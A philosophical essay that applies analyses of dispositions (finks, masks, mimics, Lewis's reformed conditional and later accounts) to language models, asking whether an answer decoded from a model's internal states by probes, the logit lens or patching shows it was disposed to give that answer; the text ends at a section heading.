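# When is a language model disposed to say something it never says?

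## Dispositions, language models and the answers found inside them

A disposition is a tendency to respond to some condition in a certain way. Glass is disposed to shatter when something strikes it, and an irascible person is disposed to get angry when provoked. A thing can have a disposition without ever showing it. Most of the glasses on a shelf will stay whole, but they are still fragile. Philosophers have long asked what makes this true, and the question has recently been applied to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text one word or word-fragment at a time. Researchers can decode a good deal from the numbers a model computes before it produces each word, including answers it never writes. When does decoding such an answer show that the model was disposed to give it?

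In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to produce one correct value out of roughly fifty candidates, and in one setting it did so about a quarter of the time. Using only the trials it got wrong, the experimenters trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the correct value from the model's last internal state before output. The probe was right 73.9 per cent of the time, some 37 times the rate of chance. In a purer version of this case, the model would answer wrongly or refuse every time anyone asked, and a probe would read the right answer from its internal state every time. One is inclined to say that such a model was disposed to give the right answer, because its internal state contains that answer, and equally inclined to deny it, because nobody has ever got the model to give it.

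### Stimulus, manifestation and bearer

Philosophers describe a disposition by its stimulus, the condition that triggers it, and its manifestation, the response that shows it. For fragility these are roughly striking and breaking, though twisting may also trigger it, and a fragile thing may splinter or collapse instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) therefore distinguishes conventional dispositions, such as fragility, whose everyday names don't specify the stimulus and manifestation, from canonical ones, such as the disposition to break in response to a blow, which specify both. "The model knows the capital of Australia" describes a conventional disposition, because it doesn't specify which prompts should bring out the knowledge or which replies would count. "The model is disposed to reply 'Canberra' to this exact question" specifies both, so an experiment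 can test it.

A disposition also needs a bearer, the thing that has it. The bearer is obvious for a glass but less so for a chatbot, which is usually a model with hidden instructions added to its input and filters applied to its output. The model is also a stack of layers, so the bearer could be a few layers, the whole model or the whole product. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, gives an example that shows how the choice can matter. When Lewis and a certain disc come together, Lewis has a sensation of yellow. One may say that the disc is disposed to influence Lewis, that Lewis is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the pair is disposed to respond to the meeting. But suppose the meeting changed Lewis and left the disc alone, so that no sensation followed. Lewis would then lose his disposition on contact, while the disc would keep its own without ever manifesting it. The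 early and late layers of a language model can be related in much the same way.

The most natural account defines dispositions by what would happen. In Lewis's formulation, a thing x is disposed at a time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s at t. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this account, which is called the simple conditional analysis. Rudolf Carnap had earlier tried to introduce "soluble" by a rule without "would": if someone puts a thing into water, the thing is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Carnap's rule doesn't settle whether a lump of sugar that stays dry is soluble. The conditional with "would" applies to the dry lump, and also to a prompt that nobody has typed yet.

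The simple analysis also settles the opening puzzle. When people asked, the model gave some other reply, so on this analysis it was not disposed to give the right one, whatever a probe may find. But many philosophers, including Lewis, reject the analysis because of four kinds of case in which a thing has the disposition although the conditional is false, or the reverse.

### Finks, masks and mimics

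A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. If the wire is connected to a sensitive, fast-acting circuit breaker and somebody touches it, current starts to flow, but the breaker trips before the wire has delivered enough electricity to electrocute anyone. The wire is live until the breaker trips, and then it is dead. The breaker is a fink, which is something that removes a disposition when its stimulus arrives, before the disposition can show. Lewis chose this example to answer the objection that a fink would have to act instantaneously, which real devices cannot do. Electrocution takes a certain power for a certain time, so the breaker only has to act faster than that.

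A reverse fink works in the other direction and gives a thing a disposition it lacked, at the moment the stimulus arrives. A dead wire might have a sensor that switches the current on as soon as a hand comes near. Whoever touches it gets a shock, yet as long as nobody does, the wire is dead. (The labels are slippery. C. B. Martin, who introduced the wire examples in 1994, used "electro-fink" for the machine that brings the wire to life and "reverse cycle" for the one that kills it.)

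A mask, which some authors call an antidote, leaves the disposition in place but blocks the response. The standard example is a fragile glass in packing material, which survives when the parcel is struck even though it still has the structure that makes glass break. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, contrast masks with finks using a household fire that is disposed to burn the building down if it gets too hot. A heat detector might set off a sprinkler that douses the fire, which is finking. Or it might drop steel plates around the fireplace, so that the fire burns as dangerously as before but cannot spread, which is masking. The distinction can blur, since firefighters who drench a burning building both interfere with the burning and make the building less disposed to burn.

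The remaining case is the mimic, which produces a disposition's typical response in a thing that lacks the disposition. An iron cooking pot is not fragile, but it will fly apart at a tap if someone attaches a grenade with a sensitive detonator to it.

The simple analysis therefore fails in both directions. A disposition can be present when the conditional is false, as with a fink or a mask, or missing when the conditional is true, as with a reverse fink or a mimic. The second kind of failure deserves as much attention as the first for language models. For example, if the software around a model appends "please consult a doctor" to every medical reply, users will see the sentence every time but can't infer from it what the model itself is disposed to write.

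Lewis repaired the conditional by asking what the thing would do if it kept the inner property that causes the response. He designed this repair for finks, and it handles masks less well. Philosophers also disagree about obstacles within the thing itself. Some think a thing can mask its own disposition, while others think a thing with such an obstacle lacks the disposition. The opening puzzle is part of this dispute, because whatever kept the model from giving the right answer was part of the model.

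### From prompt to token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside models, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector (a long list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the result.

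Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and this running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of methods for studying the internals of models, write it as a sum. In slightly simplified notation, the stream after layer L is

h(L) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(L) + MLP(L)],

where h(0) is the vector for the input token and each bracket holds what one layer added.

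After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The program picks a token, either by sampling at random according to these probabilities or by taking the most probable one, then appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

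How a model fills in the sum depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training usually has two stages. Developers first train the model to predict text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then train it on sample conversations and human preferences, which produces an instruction-tuned model that answers questions but declines some of them.

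Because the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate how much each layer raised or lowered a particular word's logit. (The model rescales the vector before the unembedding, so the contributions add up exactly only if one holds the scale fixed.) Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the only two possible answers are "Sydney" and "Canberra". "Sydney" has a logit of 5 throughout, while "Canberra" starts at 0. Layer 10 adds 12 to "Canberra", which puts it 7 points ahead. If the model stopped there, softmax would give "Canberra" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁷), or 99.9 per cent. Then layer 20 subtracts 14, so "Canberra" ends at −2, 7 points behind, with a probability of about 0.09 per cent.

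The model replies "Sydney". If the program always picks the most probable token, "Canberra" will never appear, but if it samples, "Canberra" will appear about once in 1,100 replies. So whether the model ever says something can depend as much on how the program picks tokens as on the model itself.

On the simple analysis, the whole toy model was not disposed to say "Canberra", although its first ten layers, joined directly to the unembedding, were. Layer 20 looks more like packing material than a circuit-breaker, because it leaves the weights of layer 10 unchanged and outweighs what they contribute. Unlike packing material, though, layer 20 is part of the model.

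### Reading and intervening

In a real model, researchers have to look for the equivalents of the +12 and the −14, and there are four common ways to do it. Two only read the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it runs, and so establish correlations. The other two change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

To build a probe, researchers collect activations from many inputs, label each with the property that interests them, and train a small model to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe just multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant. If a probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property, but Barez and colleagues list several reasons why the model may not rely on that information. The probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property. The information may be left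 over from earlier processing, with no later layer that uses it. A probe with enough capacity can also find patterns in noise, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

A probe can find the correct answer inside a model that barely leans towards giving it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that chooses between two classes and always outputs class zero, although its logit for class one varies with the correct answer. Suppose the logit for class zero is always 10, and the logit for class one is 2 when class one is correct and 1 when it is not. A probe can learn to tell 1 from 2, and it will be right on every trial the model gets wrong. But on those trials class one still trails by 8 points, and no earlier stage of the model favoured it before a later stage suppressed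 it.

The probe behind the 73.9 per cent figure read the final layer, which is followed only by the output step, so any suppression by a layer had already happened. The correct value may have been a strong candidate that was not chosen, like "Canberra", or it may have left a faint but reliable trace that never came close to being chosen. A probe would be equally accurate in either case. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* takes the result to support the hypothesis that the information was "present but not used", but the probe alone supports only the claim that it was present.

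The logit lens, also a reading method, comes closer to the question of what the model was about to say. It applies the model's own unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the computation stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In the toy model, "Canberra" would score highest after layer 10 and "Sydney" after layer 20. Lincroft and colleagues saw a similar change in a workshop for philosophy graduate students. One participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that several layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". The participant was right to be unsure how to draw firm conclusions from this, because middle layers need not store information in the format that the unembedding expects. A high-scoring token may therefore be an artefact, and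 information the model depends on may not appear as a token at all.

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares the two reading methods. At each layer, it measures the difference between how well a linear probe predicts the correct next token and how well the model's own unembedding does. Where the probe does better, the residual stream contains information that the output step would not yet express. The paper calls the information that the unembedding exposes "used information". This sense of "used" is narrower than the philosophers' sense, because the measurement does not involve altering anything in the model to test whether it depends on that information.

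Ablation does alter something. The experimenter removes a component, or erases one direction from the residual stream, and compares the output before and after. To erase a direction w from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w.

If deleting a component impairs the behaviour, the model needed that component. If nothing changes, the model may still have used it, because models often have backup routes to the same result. Suppression can also hide a component's contribution. In the toy model, deleting layer 20 returns "Canberra" to 99.9 per cent, which shows that layer 20 was suppressing it. If layer 10 is deleted instead, the reply is still "Sydney". An experimenter who looked only at the reply would conclude that layer 10 played no part, although it had contributed 12 points, a difference visible only in the logits.

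Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. In the example that Lincroft and colleagues use, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers. One demonstration used a slightly longer version of the prompt and copied the activation from layer 20 at the word "Tower". The logit lens ranked "France" first there and "Paris" only third, but the patch still changed "Rome" to "Paris", so the token an activation most resembles need not be the answer it causes.

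Interventions rarely explain a behaviour fully either. Barez and colleagues report that the components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour together typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of its variance.

### Encoded, used, disposed, intended

Reports of hidden answers tend to run together four claims that call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model encodes the content, meaning that one can decode it from the activations. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studies models whose Yes/No answers about cause and effect fail to match the evidence provided, and it uses the word "encode" only when three conditions are met. First, a linear readout must recover the answer that the evidence supports. Second, when a minimal change to the item reverses the causal direction, the same readout must reverse too, which shows that it follows the direction and not the wording. Third,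 sham and random readouts of the same form must do no better than chance. The gap between the readout's accuracy and that of the model's own Yes/No answers then measures how much the output leaves out. The paper explicitly claims only a mismatch between internal state and output, not anything like human understanding.

The claim that a model uses the content is causal, so testing it requires an intervention. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat encoding and use as two conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a representation. They add that a representation must also be capable of being wrong, which requires some account of what the state is supposed to track. In their example, a probe can tell from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and when researchers erase that information, the model starts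 to get its verbs wrong. So the model both encodes grammatical number and uses it. The model uses this information to write "are" instead of "is", but it does not follow that it is disposed to say the word "plural".

To say that a model is disposed to say something is to make a claim about what it would output under a stated stimulus, allowing for finks, masks and mimics. This is not simply a stronger claim than saying that the model uses information it encodes, because it can be true of a model that nobody is running. Such a model has no activations, so it encodes nothing in them and uses nothing, but it is still disposed to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, much as a glass in a cupboard is still fragile.

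The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduce in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists the words that an activation is, on average, "disposed to make the model say". It estimates how a small change to the activation would affect the tokens the model produces now or later, and averages the effect over a thousand prompts. Anthropic, where the work was done, describes these words in plain language as things the model could talk about if someone asked, which sounds much like the simple conditional analysis. The measurement supports a weaker claim, because the disposition belongs to the activation, as with Lewis's disc, and the average covers many contexts, so later layers may still suppress the word in any one of them.

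Saying that a model intends to say something is a stronger claim than saying it is disposed to. A model that completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" shows a disposition, and Millière and Buckner describe it as one, using it as an example of a purely associative step. An intention would have to involve something like a goal that guides what the model does. Philosophers disagree about what would establish one. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that people already reliably describe language models as answering questions, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so we can justifiably attribute these to a model without examining its internals. Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein are more cautious. They find good evidence of internal representations, but they doubt that a model has stable beliefs for an intention to rest on, because its answers shift with the wording of a prompt.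 A word that appears in the middle layers and then disappears does not settle the disagreement, since "steward" may have been no more than a common neighbour of "pilot" and "actress".

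## A protected glass: how a disposition can exist and never show

If the simple conditional analysis were right, a model that would answer "Sydney" could not be disposed to answer "Canberra", and no probe could show otherwise. So it matters whether the case against the analysis holds up. C. B. Martin's electro-fink can make a dead wire live on contact, or a live wire dead. The first case counts against the claim that the conditional is sufficient for the disposition, and the second against the claim that it is necessary. Philosophers discussed the argument for years before Martin published it.

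The dead wire would carry a current if touched, so the conditional is true of it even though it is not live. The conditional is false of the live wire, because that wire stops being live when touched and no current flows.

### Timing, and a sorcerer

*Finkish Dispositions* describes how someone could defend the analysis by asking how fast the machine works. If the machine takes a moment to kill the wire, current flows into the conductor during that moment, so the conditional is true after all. If the machine acts instantly, the example depends on instantaneous causation, which is so far from ordinary experience that our judgements about it deserve little trust. Letting the machine detect the approaching hand doesn't avoid this dilemma. To work out what would happen if a conductor touched the wire at noon, we normally keep everything before noon as it actually was and add only the touch. No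 hand actually approached, so the machine would not have reacted, and the wire would conduct.

Lewis replies that many dispositions take time to produce a response. Tiny cracks have to spread before a glass breaks, and annoyance has to build up before somebody loses their temper. If the disposition disappears partway through, the process stops and the response never happens. His circuit-breaker interrupts an electrocution this way. He adds that the disposition to begin the process is not finkish, since the wire would start to conduct. The same distinction applies to language models, because they write a sentence one token at a time. If a model stops after three words, we know it was disposed to begin the sentence, but not whether it was ever disposed to finish it.

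Another defence accepts that the wire changes on contact but suggests that it may never have been simply disposed to conduct. It may have had only a compound disposition, part of which was to stop being conductive when touched. Lewis replies with the example of a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. He does nothing to the glass, but if anyone struck it, he would instantly cast a spell to make it sturdy before it could break. So the glass would not break if struck. But an unprotected glass from the same production line is surely disposed to break, and the two are physically identical. If things that are exactly alike inside have the same dispositions, at least under the same laws of nature, then the sorcerer's glass is also disposed to break. It also has no disposition to protect itself, because the other glass has none. Schlosser's *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited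 and revised* gives the reverse case, in which the sorcerer would make a tough plastic cup brittle at the moment of impact. The cup would break if struck, but it is not fragile.

The argument assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that they depend on the thing itself and not on its surroundings. Lewis supports this assumption with the example of Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie will come to harm, but the disposition that protects him belongs to his brother. Similarly, if a separate filter deletes a chatbot's insults, the politeness that users see is not a disposition of the model.

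### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis thought that the conditional needed repair, and he built the repair around the causal basis of a disposition, the property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response. For a glass this is presumably something in its molecular structure. Slightly reworded, the reformed analysis is:

> x is disposed at t to respond to s with r if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t such that, for some later time t′, if s happened to x at t and x kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of r.

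The dead wire doesn't qualify, because x must already have B at t and the machine would give the wire the necessary property only on contact. Willie's brother cannot make Willie dangerous, because B must be intrinsic. In the conditional, we also suppose that x keeps B until t′, long enough for the process to finish. For the sorcerer's glass, this means imagining that someone strikes it and its structure survives the spell. That is more far-fetched than a strike alone, but two conditionals can be true together: if someone struck the glass, it would not break, and if someone struck it and it kept its structure, it would.

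B must help to cause the response, which excludes irrelevant properties. The plastic cup would keep its colour and would break, but its colour would not help to cause the breaking. The cause must also be "x-complete", meaning that it includes everything within x that contributes to the response. This condition deals with a subtler case that Martin pointed out to Lewis, in which a cup has half of the structure that breaking requires and would acquire the other half on impact. The half it already has would be a cause of the breaking, but the cup is not fragile yet.

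Why not simply suppose that the inside of the glass stays exactly as it is? Because a glass whose inside never changes cannot bend or vibrate, so it cannot break either. Lewis remarks that it would astonish a sufficiently knowledgeable observer. The corresponding mistake with a language model would be to hold its activations fixed along with its weights, which would leave it unable to process the prompt. A property of the weights is a better candidate for B, since in ordinary use the weights stay the same while the model runs. (The reformed analysis also allows one thing to have two opposite dispositions, a consequence that becomes important when the obstacle is inside the thing.)

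### The glass in its box

The fragile glass in packing material is a harder case for Lewis than the sorcerer's glass, and Alexander Bird used cases like it against him in 1998. Bird calls the packing an antidote, meaning something that breaks the causal chain leading to the response before the response occurs. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* gives the example of a device that absorbs the shock waves in a glass. Supposing that the glass keeps B does not help, because the packing would not remove B anyway. The reformed analysis therefore implies, as the simple one does, that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck.

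Lewis had already considered masks, which Mark Johnston described in 1992, and doubted that they raised a substantive issue. Roughly defined, a poison is a substance disposed to kill anyone who ingests it. One can correct this to "anyone who ingests it without its antidote", or keep the rough definition and add that antidotes mask the disposition. Lewis suspected that these were two ways of describing the same facts. He preferred the correction, since even someone who talks of masks will want to say that the poison has the disposition in the corrected definition. Similarly, one can say that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing.

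This is a reasonable way to define poisons, but it is hard to reconcile with Lewis's use of the sorcerer case. He relied on duplicates there to defeat the simple analysis, so they should also count against his own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an unpacked duplicate of the glass is undoubtedly disposed to break when struck. If dispositions are intrinsic, the packed glass must have that disposition too, even if it also has the more specific one.

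Lewis treats mimics similarly, by specifying the response more precisely. In one of his stories, a man who hates styrofoam tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck. Lewis suggests that fragility means breaking through a certain direct and standard process. The dish doesn't break that way, so it isn't fragile. But he denies that every disposition requires such a process. HIV kills indirectly, by disabling the body's defences against other pathogens, and everyone still calls it a lethal virus.

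Schlosser proposes a more general repair, which is to ask what would happen if the stimulus, the causal basis and the response depended on one another only through the interaction by which the stimulus and the basis directly produce the response. No packing would then interfere, so the glass would break, and it therefore counts as disposed to break. The iron pot with the grenade on it does not count as disposed to break when tapped, because the tap would break it only indirectly, through the explosion. But Schlosser lets the response depend on ordinary background conditions, such as oxygen for a match, so we have to decide whether the absence of packing is a background condition or the absence of an interference, which is much the same question that Lewis left to book-keeping.

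### In defence of the simple analysis

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck without packing, and it would break if struck that way. Choi can still call the glass fragile. He defines fragility as a disposition to break in the standard way in response to a strike free of finks, masks and mimics, and then applies the simple conditional to that definition. The packed glass is fragile because it would break if such a strike occurred. This approach treats all the troublesome cases in the same way and needs no causal basis, whereas Lewis needs a different device for each kind of case.

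The usual objection is that nobody can list everything the strike must be free of. *On Two Recent Defenses* argues that Choi must either leave the list open or end it with "and anything else that stops fragile things from breaking", which uses the notion he set out to define. Accounts that appeal to ideal or normal conditions also imply that the packed glass is fragile, because it would break if struck in normal conditions, but they face the same choice. If "normal" just means that nothing prevents the breaking, the account reduces to the trivial claim that the glass would break unless it didn't. Gundersen holds that the conditional needs to be true only in standard or sufficiently nearby environments, but admits that it is hard to say which those are.

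The objection is less of a problem for an experimenter than for a philosopher who wants a definition. An experimenter who tests a model with its filter on and then off doesn't need a list of every possible filter, because the result concerns only that filter.

In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek defends the simple analysis more selectively, separating the everyday statement "the glass is fragile" from the philosopher's formula "the glass is disposed to break when struck". The sorcerer's glass is fragile, he says, but it is not disposed to break when struck, because it is disposed to become sturdy. He rejects Lewis's principle about duplicates because, he argues, a match in a kitchen is disposed to light but an identical match in a vacuum is not. By this reasoning, the packed glass is fragile but is not disposed to break when struck in its present surroundings.

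Hájek nevertheless thinks the simple analysis is false, because of examples that need no magic or machinery. Imagine a fragile glass with a 90 per cent chance of breaking when struck. Someone strikes it and it survives. It is false that the glass would break if struck, since it was struck and didn't break, but it was still disposed to break and survived by luck. Or imagine a fragile glass with one strong spot. It might survive, because the blow might land there. Hájek calls such dispositions "minkish". Language models that sample their tokens resemble the lucky glass, so his objection is harder to set aside for them than the sorcerer example is.

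### Proportions and possibilities

*On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) lists five further problems for analyses that use a single conditional, even ones that handle finks and masks. A sturdy block may have one weak spot, an Achilles' heel. The nearest possible blow may also happen to land there. One glass can be more fragile than another, but a conditional is either true or false. What counts as fragile varies with the context, and some dispositions, such as talkativeness, seem to have no particular stimulus.

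Their own proposal is that x is disposed to give r in response to s if and only if x would give r in a suitable proportion of the cases in which s occurs. Each case is a scenario that specifies everything causally relevant, including the force and angle of the blow, the packing and any sorcerers. The packed glass is disposed to break because it would break in enough of these cases, even though it would not break in its actual situation. A more fragile glass would break in a larger proportion of them. The context and the stimulus together determine what proportion is suitable.

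It is hard to say what a proportion means here, because there are infinitely many ways to strike a glass and no obvious way to weight them. Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that the conditionals have to be maximally specific, more so than Manley and Wasserman imply. Language models make part of this problem easier, because an experimenter can run the same prompt a thousand times with different random seeds and count the replies. But the experimenter still has to choose the surroundings, and if every run has a filter in place, the proportion may be zero for the same reason that a boxed glass never breaks.

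Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that the trouble lies in the conditional form itself. Suppose one vase, Ming, breaks when struck with a force of 5 newtons or more, and a more delicate one, Meissen, breaks at 1 newton. Both are disposed to break when struck, but no single conditional captures that disposition. "It would break if struck with at least 1 newton" is false of Ming, which would survive a blow of 2 newtons. "It would break if struck with at least 5 newtons" is true of both, but it implies that Meissen's breaking at 2 newtons would not count as manifesting its disposition, when it plainly would. No other threshold works for every vase. Vetter concludes that nearly every ordinary disposition would need infinitely many conditionals.

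She proposes to define dispositions by what is possible, without mentioning a stimulus, so that a thing is fragile if and only if it can break easily. To handle masks, we consider possible situations in which the thing keeps its intrinsic features while its surroundings vary as much as possible. A vase in front of a bulldozer can break more easily than one wrapped in styrofoam, but the two may be equally fragile, because neither the bulldozer nor the styrofoam gets special weight. So the packed glass is fragile. This approach is attractive for conventional dispositions such as "knows the capital of Australia", which many prompts might bring out, but it fits less well when the question is what a model would reply to one particular prompt.

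### Causal models

Two recent accounts describe dispositions with the tools that scientists use to represent causes. Gebharter and Fischer (2019), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, use networks in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability given its direct causes. They write do(x) for an intervention that sets a variable to the value x, as opposed to merely observing that it has that value. In its simplest form, things of a certain kind are disposed to give response y to stimulus x if and only if, in some context c,

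P(y | do(x, c)) > P(y | do(c)).

Suppose people drop one glass in ten. An unpacked glass has an 80 per cent chance of breaking if dropped and a 1 per cent chance otherwise. With packing, the chance is 1 per cent either way. If we remove the packing, the overall chance of breaking is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 8.9 per cent, and dropping the glass raises it to 80 per cent. If we leave the packing in, dropping the glass changes nothing. A glass is disposed to break if dropping it raises the chance of breaking in at least one suitable context, so this glass has the disposition with or without the packing.

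The same method can reveal a cause that acts along two paths whose effects cancel out. Changing the cause makes no difference overall, but changing it while holding one path constant shows the effect of the other. The toy model is similar, since layer 10 raised "Canberra" by 12 points and layer 20 lowered it by 14.

Gebharter and Fischer accept some surprising consequences. They accept that Martin's dead wire was disposed to conduct all along, because touching it brings a current when the machine is on, and that finks are a kind of mask. They also accept that a styrofoam plate is fragile and that the man who hates styrofoam merely enables it to break. They take the styrofoam result as a reason to distrust fictional examples, but a more natural conclusion is that "some context" is too weak a condition.

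Friend (2023), in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, uses equations in which the right-hand side determines the left. Friend's main example is a buoyant object tied to a weight, and the packed glass has the same form:

broken ⇐ fragile × struck × (1 − packed),

where each variable is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it isn't. With packing, the result is always 0. But if one sets "packed" to 0 and keeps "fragile" at 1, the equation reduces to broken ⇐ struck. On Friend's account a thing has a disposition if and only if such a reduced equation, which links the response to the stimulus alone, is a special case of the true one. So the packed glass is disposed to break. (One must keep "fragile" at the value the thing actually has. A sturdy mug obeys the same full equation, and setting its "fragile" to 1 would make it fragile by decree.) Friend answers the charge of triviality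 by pointing out that the equation gives a specific reason why the response may fail to appear, namely that it has other causes.

The reduced equation also requires that the response not occur without the stimulus. This excludes some cases that the simple analysis wrongly counts as dispositions. An object that would otherwise sink will rise in water if a fishing line is pulling it up, but it would also rise in air, so its rising doesn't show that it is buoyant. Similarly, a model that replies "Sydney" to every prompt would give that reply if someone asked for the largest city in Australia, but not because of the question.

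### Dispositions that could never show

A packed glass can be unpacked, but Saul Kripke imagined a case where the obstacle is harder to remove, a shade of yellow that would instantly kill anyone who saw it. If colours are dispositions to produce sensations in people, this shade seems to have a disposition to produce a sensation that nobody could live long enough to have. Lewis thinks a dispositional theory of colour can accommodate this case, because seeing the shade would destroy the observer's disposition to have the sensation but leave the shade's own disposition intact, with no opportunity to manifest.

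Vetter and Busse, in *Modal dispositionalism and necessary perfect masks*, consider masks that are both perfect and necessary. A perfect mask makes it impossible for a disposition to manifest while the mask is present, and a necessary mask could not have been absent. In one of their examples, a necessarily existing, all-powerful and benevolent God ensures that the world takes the best possible course. Someone is disposed to sing, but their singing would take the world off that course. In another, the laws of nature and the first state of the universe are both necessary and together determine that the person never sings.

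Such masks threaten the view that possibilities depend on dispositions, so that a vase can break because something is disposed to make it break. On that view, the singer's disposition makes singing possible. But if the mask necessarily exists and necessarily prevents the singing, singing is impossible. One can avoid the contradiction by defining possibility so that it also requires the absence of such a mask, by denying that the singer has the disposition, or by denying that the mask can coexist with it. Vetter and Busse see drawbacks in all three, because the view's main appeal was that a possibility could depend on a single object. If the singer has the disposition only when no such mask exists anywhere, the disposition no longer depends only on what the singer is like.

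In 2012, Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan defended a different kind of unmanifestable disposition, one whose stimulus or response is impossible. For example, we might say that a mathematician is disposed to be astonished if someone shows her the largest prime number. No such number exists, so no one can show it to her. The standard theory of conditionals gives little help, because it makes every conditional with an impossible "if" clause true, and a stone would then also be disposed to be astonished by the largest prime. One response is to change the theory. Another is to deny that such dispositions exist and say that the mathematician has a more modest one, such as a disposition to be astonished by an apparently sound proof. On Vetter's account, nothing can have a disposition whose response is impossible, since nothing can do what is impossible.

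Denying that anything can be disposed to do the impossible makes little difference for language models. No model can state the largest prime, but a model may well be disposed to write a numeral and call it the largest prime. Perfect masks matter more in practice. A filter might delete a sentence every time the model writes it, but this mask is not necessary in Vetter and Busse's sense, because an engineer can switch the filter off.

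### When the thing is a model

With a model for x, a prompt for s and a sentence for r, the accounts take these forms:

| Account | The model is disposed to respond to s with r if and only if … |
|---|---|
| Simple conditional | it would write r if it received s (for Choi, one can build the absence of interference into s) |
| *Finkish Dispositions* | its weights have some property such that, if s arrived and the property lasted until the sentence was complete, the two would cause r, with nothing else in the model contributing |
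| Manley and Wasserman | it would write r in a suitable proportion of the fully specified cases in which it receives s |
| Vetter | it can write r easily enough, with its weights as they are and its surroundings free to vary (s plays no part) |
| Gebharter and Fischer | in some setting of the other variables, supplying s makes r more probable |
| Friend | "r if s, and otherwise not" is a special case of the true equation for r |

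The choice of response matters as much as the choice of account. Suppose a sentence has twelve tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 90 per cent, given the tokens before it. The model will write exactly that sentence about 28 per cent of the time, since 0.9¹² is about 0.28. On the simple analysis, with Hájek's interpretation of the conditional, it is false that the model would write that sentence. If the response r is instead any sentence that names Canberra as the capital, the probability may be close to 100 per cent.

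The causal Bayes net account is too permissive here. Someone could add a hidden instruction to answer "Atlantis" whenever a user asks for the capital of Australia. With that instruction in place, the question makes "Atlantis" much more likely, so the account implies that almost any model that follows instructions is already disposed to give that answer. Manley and Wasserman's account avoids this if such instructions make up only a small share of the cases. It also allows for chance, and an experimenter can estimate the proportion of cases in which the model gives the answer. It is probably the most useful account for a fixed prompt, as long as one states which surroundings the cases include.

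What counts as the model's surroundings depends on where the model ends. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into logits. The sampling method, hidden instructions and filters are then background conditions, like the packing around the glass. Harding and Sharadin regard this choice as largely a convention, and suggest that it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. By that standard, a filter that no evaluator ever removes counts as part of the model.

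They analyse capability, also with a conditional. Roughly, a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents. Testing a capability requires a set of queries and a standard of success. For adding two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers and success means giving their sum.

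A capability therefore concerns whether a model would succeed at a task if it tried, while a disposition concerns whether it would give a particular response if it received a certain prompt. A model that answers every request for a Latin poem with an apology is disposed to apologise, but it may still be able to write the poem. Another model may be disposed to reply "Canberra" to one exact question without being able to name capitals in general. Harding and Sharadin also allow the standard of success to apply to a model's internal states, for example by requiring it to represent some property of the input. A decoded answer could then count as evidence that the model is able to work out the capital of Australia, even if it is disposed to say "Sydney" every time.

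## A reactor and a berry: when the obstacle is part of the thing itself

If training stops a language model from giving some answer, the obstacle will usually be in the model's own weights. Refusals may work this way. Layer 20 of the toy model, which suppressed "Canberra", is an obstacle of this kind. The packed glass and the sorcerer's glass don't settle such cases, because their obstacles are outside the glass. Can a thing have a disposition that another part of it always blocks?

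### Uranium, rods and a fail-safe

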